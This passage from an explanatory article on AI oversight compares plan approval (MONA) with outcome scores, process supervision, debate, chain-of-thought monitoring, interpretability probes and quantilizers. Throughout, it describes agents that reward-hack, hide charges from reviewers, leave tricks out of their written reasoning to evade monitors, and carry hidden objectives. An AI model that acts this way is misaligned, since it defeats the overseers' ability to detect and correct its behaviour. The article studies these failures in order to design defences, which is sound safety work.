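Nobody knows the starting share, and the final figure depends heavily on it. If 10% of agents had a hidden objective, the same two checks would leave about 2.2%, and if 0.1% did, about 0.02%. In the table, each agent is also a separate individual, but a company often runs many copies of one model, and either all the copies have the hidden objective or none do. The 0.2% is then the probability that every copy has it, so the company can't assume that a few bad agents will be outnumbered by good ones.

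### What makes a test independent

A plan that satisfied one reviewer will probably satisfy a second, so a second review isn't an independent test. A more useful test relies on evidence other than what the agent wrote for its reviewer, as the nationality swap in the loan experiment did. Other tests could compare the agent's behaviour when an opportunity is present and when it is absent, or examine the network's internal activity.

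It does little harm if the reviewer and the test would catch some of the same agents. In the worst case for this example, all 150 concealing agents that the reviewer refused are among the 800 that the test would have caught. The test then catches 650 of the remaining 850 and misses 200, which raises the final share from 0.20% to 0.24%.

The company loses much more if it trains the agent to pass the test. Suppose this training cuts the share of concealing agents that the test catches from 80% to 20%. The final share of concealing agents then rises to about 0.8%, close to what approval alone achieved, while the company's records still show that the agent passed. The monitor in the loan experiment failed in this way, so the company should keep the test's results out of the reward.

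The company also has to check whether the test catches 80%. It can measure this only on agents that it knows have a hidden objective, so someone has to create them deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues call their own environments "model organisms of misalignment", after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease under controlled conditions. A developer could likewise train several models with known hidden objectives, mix them with ordinary models and ask testers to pick out the ones with hidden objectives.

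A small trial of this kind leaves a lot of uncertainty. If testers catch eight out of ten such models, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In the illustrative example, the share of concealing agents that get through would then range from about 0.03% to 0.56%. If testers catch 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to about 66% to 90%.

Testing more models would narrow the interval, but the trial may still overstate how often testers would find hidden objectives in practice. An objective that developers plant through brief extra training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually while a model learns to do useful work. The testers also know that some of the models have a hidden objective, so they may search harder than they would in a routine check. A trial gives a better estimate if it includes several ways of planting the objective and some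 rounds in which no model has a planted objective.

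## Choosing between plan approval and other oversight methods

A company can supplement or replace plan approval with several other methods, including tests for hidden objectives. This table compares the main ones. "Plan approval" here means an approval reward under MONA. A company can put an approval checkpoint in front of an agent trained by any of these methods.

| Method | Subject of judgement | Timing | What the overseer needs | Capability lost | Remaining failure |
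|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scores | The result | After the task | A measure that the agent can't distort | None | Any hack that raises the score |
| Plan approval | One step or plan | Before later results | An idea of why the step is useful | Good strategies that look pointless | Hacks within one step |
| Summed step rewards | Each step, often with the result | During or after the task | The ability to recognise a good step | Little, if the scores are accurate | Hacks spread over several steps |
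| Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | A plan, step or result, with AI help | Before or after acting | The ability to check the help | Strategies that nobody can explain | Mistakes that the helpers share or hide |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Written reasoning | During or after the task | The ability to recognise bad reasoning | None, if kept out of the reward | Reasons that the agent doesn't write down |
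| Interpretability | Activity inside the network | At any time | Knowledge of which patterns matter | None, if kept out of training | Patterns that nobody has identified |
| Imitation | Similarity to human work | During training | The ability to do the task | Anything better than the examples | Human mistakes |
| Quantilization | Scores of many possible plans | Before acting | A safe source of ordinary plans | The very best plans | Harm that is common in ordinary plans |
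| Conservative agents | The worst plausible result | Before acting | Safe examples, or time to take over | Unfamiliar plans | Harm from familiar actions |

### Process supervision and the problem with sums

Process supervision is the oversight method most similar to plan approval. Researchers usually trace it to two papers, neither of which trained a model on summed step rewards.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on school arithmetic. They counted wrong answers and correct answers reached through a faulty step. In one example of the second kind, a model wrote that a man who changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still got the right total. A model that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the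 22.3% for a model that imitated people's written solutions. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

The researchers also trained two judges. One predicted whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the other, trained on human labels, predicted whether the steps so far were correct. To train with the step judge, they treated each step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the researchers added the highest-scoring one to the solution. The model then learned from the finished solutions. Later rewards never affected the choice of an earlier step, so this was close to MONA.

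The experiment therefore gives an early estimate of how much accuracy is lost when training looks only one step ahead. When each model gave a single answer per problem, with no judge to pick the best of several, the model trained step by step got 34.4% of problems wrong. The model trained on scores for whole solutions got 31.2% wrong, the one trained on final answers got 35.0% wrong, and the starting model got 41.1% wrong. The loss was small, but arithmetic is a favourable case because sound steps usually lead to the right answer. The people who labelled the steps could also see a correct solution, which an engineer judging a new plan can't.

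In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder maths problems and trained a judge on them. They had the judge pick the best of many solutions, and did no reinforcement learning. Its picks were right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers.

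This judge scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. One bad step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score, whereas if the estimates were summed, good steps could make up for it.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on the sum of a judge's scores for each step collapsed almost immediately. The judge gave high scores to steps that set out an approach, so the model learned to write those and never solve the problem. The researchers instead gave the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to later steps. Suppose two planning steps score 0.8 each, a wrong calculation scores −0.5 and a closing remark scores 0.2. With summing, the first step gets credit of 1.3,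 so training encourages it even though the solution is wrong. With the new method, the first three steps each get −0.5 and the closing remark gets nothing. On small models, this method did about as well as training on checkable answers, in less than a third of the training steps.

In the cloud-bill job, summing the scores favours the narrow report by 1.6 to 1.3. Taking the minimum gives both reports 0.6, which removes the incentive for the trick, but only with these particular scores. If step 4 scored 0.5 instead of 0.6 after a complete report, the minimum would favour the narrow report by 0.6 to 0.5. Taking the minimum limits how much a high later score can contribute, but unlike MONA it still lets later scores affect earlier steps.

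Models have found other ways to exploit step judges. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share of correct steps, and others that put a whole solution into one step to score one out of one. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned rising rewards for good working habits while its results got worse. It kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight on step rewards to zero partway through training fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, barely better than the 0.559 from training on results alone.

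DeepSeek's researchers abandoned step judges while developing R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether an intermediate step was right, and they concluded that a learned judge would inevitably lead to reward hacking. MONA has the same three problems. An overseer who rewards every sensible-looking inspection will also get an agent that never finishes, unless she considers whether another inspection would help.

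More recent work often gives the step judge more information about results. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) computes the reward for a step as

o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

where o is the final outcome and the rest is the average of m separate judgements of that step. The judge sees how the environment responded to the action, and adding o makes every step's reward depend on the final result as well. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found step scores most useful when the judge had seen the rest of the attempt, which is exactly what MONA withholds.

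Farquhar and colleagues object that this kind of training rewards a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome score, which makes a bad process harder to detect. The best reply is that developers have trained working agents this way, whereas nobody appears to have shown that MONA can train a useful agent on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, explains that a single reward at the end gives less information about each step as tasks get longer, and that information about results helps to make up for this. These practical advantages don't answer the safety objection, because a judge who knows that a trick succeeded may reward the preparation for it.

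### Helping the overseer judge

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. A company can use them to produce the approval for MONA, so it doesn't have to choose between them and plan approval.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, which receives a reward. Suppose one defends the cloud-bill plan and the other attacks it. The attacker can win by pointing out that the report in step 1 reads only the main account, while step 4 allows machines in a second one. The engineer may not have noticed this, but she can check the report's settings in a minute. Christiano's second system, which challenged proposals before an operator judged them, had a similar role.

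Debate relies on true objections being easier to defend than false ones. The attacker could falsely claim that moving old files will break an audit, and the engineer may reject a good plan if she can't check this. The attacker may also miss the trick, particularly if both debaters are copies of the same model with the same blind spots. A company could test debates as it would test an agent's justifications, by checking whether they help engineers tell faulty plans from sound ones.

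In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The next model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats. For the cloud bill, one copy could list the accounts the report covers and another could list the accounts that will pay for the new machines. Comparing the two lists would reveal the trick. But if each copy checks only one step, the combined verdict may be wrong even when every answer is correct, because the charges are hidden only when the two steps are taken together.

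Recursive reward modelling trains assistants on tasks that people can judge, then uses those assistants to help people judge harder ones. The company might train an assistant to match invoices to machines, which an accountant can verify, and then use it to check reports on the whole bill. But mistakes can carry over. If the assistant learned to ignore invoices in an unusual format, every later judgement that relied on it would have the same gap.

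Under MONA, the agent can take larger steps if the overseer has better help. Suppose a company wants its engineers to catch at least 90% of planted faults. Without help, they catch 92% in an hour of the agent's work but only 60% in a day's work. With an assistant, they catch 91% in a day's work. The company can then let the agent work for a day between scores, provided the agent can't do unacceptable harm in that time. Lindner told Filan that he often imagines using MONA with this kind of assisted oversight.

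Farquhar and colleagues think that every such proposal so far works only up to a point, and that this may be unavoidable. But MONA depends on these methods more than they depend on it, because it relies on the overseer to catch every hack that fits inside a step. Uesato and colleagues likewise expected that process-based training would need better human understanding to be competitive. In their example, engineers can score a computer chip's layout by its power consumption and area without knowing why it works, but they would need detailed expert knowledge to approve each design decision.

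### Monitoring reasoning and rewarding it

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble, such as an intention to hide charges. Monitoring the chain of thought needs no change to training and can reveal intentions that the submitted plan leaves out.

Monitoring becomes a different method when the monitor's verdict counts towards the reward. Suppose training in the cloud-bill job uses summed rewards, and the monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent's reasoning mentions hiding charges.

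- The complete report earns 1.3.
- The narrow report with open reasoning earns 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.
- The narrow report with reasoning that never mentions the trick earns 1.6.

The penalty makes the open hack earn less than honest work, but the silent hack still earns the most. Without the penalty, both versions of the hack earn 1.6, so training doesn't directly favor the silent one. The agent may still learn the hack, but the company is more likely to read about it and correct the reward. The loan experiment showed a similar effect, with agents satisfying a monitor while passing on nationality.

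Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to spread. They add that training usually selects more efficiently than evolution does. A company can create a milder version of this problem even if the monitor isn't part of the reward. If it trains ten agents and keeps the one whose reasoning looks cleanest to the monitor, it may be choosing the one that best hides its reasons. When the monitor raises an alarm, the company should therefore look for the cause in the task or the reward instead of retraining until the alarms stop.

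In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra. It also said that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders during training. This practice removes the model's direct incentive to write reasoning that pleases a grader, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays easy to monitor.

A chain of thought can also be incomplete without any pressure to hide things. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, and that its written steps don't necessarily represent it. A suspicious chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a clean one is that there is no problem. The engineer should stop the job if the agent writes that a second account will keep charges out of the report, but even if it doesn't write this, she still has to check which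 accounts the report covers.

### Evidence from inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. It can complement plan approval because it gives reviewers evidence besides what the agent wrote for them.

One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that classifies the numbers a network computes while it processes text. To build one for the cloud-bill agent, researchers could run the agent on many jobs, telling it in half of them that only the main account's report determines its score, and in the other half that someone will check every invoice. They would train the probe to distinguish the two cases, then run it while the agent writes a real plan. If the probe indicates that the agent is treating the second account as unchecked, the engineer has a reason to ask about that account even though the plan looks fine.

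A probe can detect a pattern that only correlates with what the researchers care about. For example, an agent might represent the fact that nobody checks an account because it intends to warn the engineer. To test whether the pattern influences the plan, the researchers can change the pattern and see whether the agent still chooses a second account. If the plan doesn't change, the pattern probably wasn't the reason, although the network may be able to reach the same choice in other ways.

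The researchers also have to know roughly what they are looking for. A probe for hidden charges wouldn't reveal that the agent aims to keep computing power for itself. If developers trained the agent to avoid triggering the probe, it could learn to represent the same thing in a form that the probe misses, as an agent can learn to leave a trick out of its written reasoning. Developers should therefore keep probes out of training, along with other tests for hidden objectives.

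### Imitation, quantilization and conservative agents

Some methods make an agent safer by limiting how hard it optimises. The simplest is to train it to imitate the company's engineers. It will then rarely invent tricks of its own, but it also won't find savings that the engineers would miss. Lindner told Filan that MONA falls between imitation and full optimisation of outcomes.

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2015, starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as those the company's engineers might write. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top portion. If it picks from the top tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the source. Suppose one in 10,000 of the ordinary plans hides charges in a second account. Even if all such plans rank near the top, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one on each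 job. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan would pick one whenever it ranked first.

The guarantee depends on the source of the plans. If earlier training has left the agent with a habit that makes one plan in five deceptive, a limit of ten times that rate gives no protection. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Over five steps, a particular sequence could become 10⁵ (100,000) times as likely, so the limit would give no protection against a trick that starts at one in 10,000. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this. Farquhar and colleagues object that designers have no good way to set the right portion or source. Filan thinks quantilizers would probably perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner saw no clear winner, since designers can adjust both methods to trade safety against performance, and wanted someone to compare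 them in experiments.

Conservative agents avoid actions whose results they can't predict. Filan described several versions, which he associated with the researcher Michael Cohen. In one, the agent knows that rewards can range from zero to a billion but has always received more than 900 million. An unfamiliar action might lead to a far lower reward, so the agent keeps to familiar ones. Another version hands control to a person when it expects a low reward, and a third chooses only among actions that a person might have taken. In the cloud bill example, such an agent would probably avoid opening a second account or let the engineer decide. It might also avoid a harmless new way of combining workloads.

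Lindner said the difficulty is getting this safety without an agent that never plans ahead. MONA addresses this by adding the overseer's foresight. Lindner suggested an agent that combines caution about a reward it doesn't fully trust with approval for useful preparation.

Developers already use a weaker form of caution called KL regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from the behaviour it had before reinforcement learning. The penalty applies without anyone needing to detect the hack. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the size of a change has little to do with its danger. Replacing one account number in the cloud-bill plan could hide the charges, even though it is a much smaller change than rewriting the whole plan in a different style, which would be harmless.

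### Rules for choosing

Outcome scores are enough when the company can measure everything it cares about, the agent can't affect the measurement, and mistakes show up before they do serious damage. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure is available. Software often comes close to meeting these conditions, because programs can check it and errors surface quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software with long-term planning, where nobody has a correct answer to compare a plan with and early errors compound. For the cloud bill, invoices that come directly from the provider and cover every account would be a much better measure than a report the agent wrote. The company would still need separate measures for lost data and broken services.

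Developers who use outcome scores usually fix hacks as they find them. Farquhar and colleagues set out four conditions for this to work: someone has to notice that the behaviour is bad, the developers have to find a fix that doesn't ruin the agent, they have to be able to switch the agent off and replace it, and all this has to happen before serious harm. If any of these fails, a good record on earlier tasks isn't much reassurance.

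Approval rewards are worth considering when the agent can influence its own measure, or when the results arrive too late to train on. The overseer must also be able to rank steps of a safe size reliably. The company can then compare the costs with a simple inequality:

(p − q) × L > C + D

Training an agent on approval instead of outcomes is worth the money if the expected loss it prevents from serious hacks is greater than the cost of collecting approval plus the value of the performance given up. Suppose a hack would cost $1 million, collecting approval costs $10,000 a year, and the agent saves $20,000 less a year when trained on approval. If approval training lowers the yearly chance of a hack from 5% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $40,000 a year and costs $30,000. If the chance after training on outcomes was only 3%, approval training prevents an expected loss of $20,000, which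 is less than it costs.

The company can't estimate p from past incidents alone, because a successful hack may look like good work in its records. It can estimate p better by giving trial agents opportunities to cheat that only the testers know about. It also shouldn't assume that q is zero, since hacks within a step remain. The company should use a program to check whatever parts of a step it can, such as whether a report includes every account number, and save the overseer's judgement for the rest. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between checks a program runs and scores a model predicts.

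A judge's scores can also help decide which work to hand to a person. In the arithmetic experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the model refused to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores. Sending an agent's lowest-scoring plans to an engineer might reduce errors in a similar way, as long as the agent hasn't learned to raise the scores of its bad plans.

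Neither outcome scores nor approval rewards are enough when one step can cause permanent harm, when nobody can judge even a very small step, or when the company has reason to suspect a hidden objective. Farquhar and colleagues say that once models look capable of copying themselves, developers should assume they will miss important kinds of reward hacking, and that MONA may then be necessary but won't be sufficient. For the cloud-bill agent, the company can withhold permission to delete backups, require a person's approval for new accounts, and keep its reasoning monitor and internal probes out of training. If part of the job requires a dangerous permission and none of these checks can catch its misuse, the company should give that part to a person.
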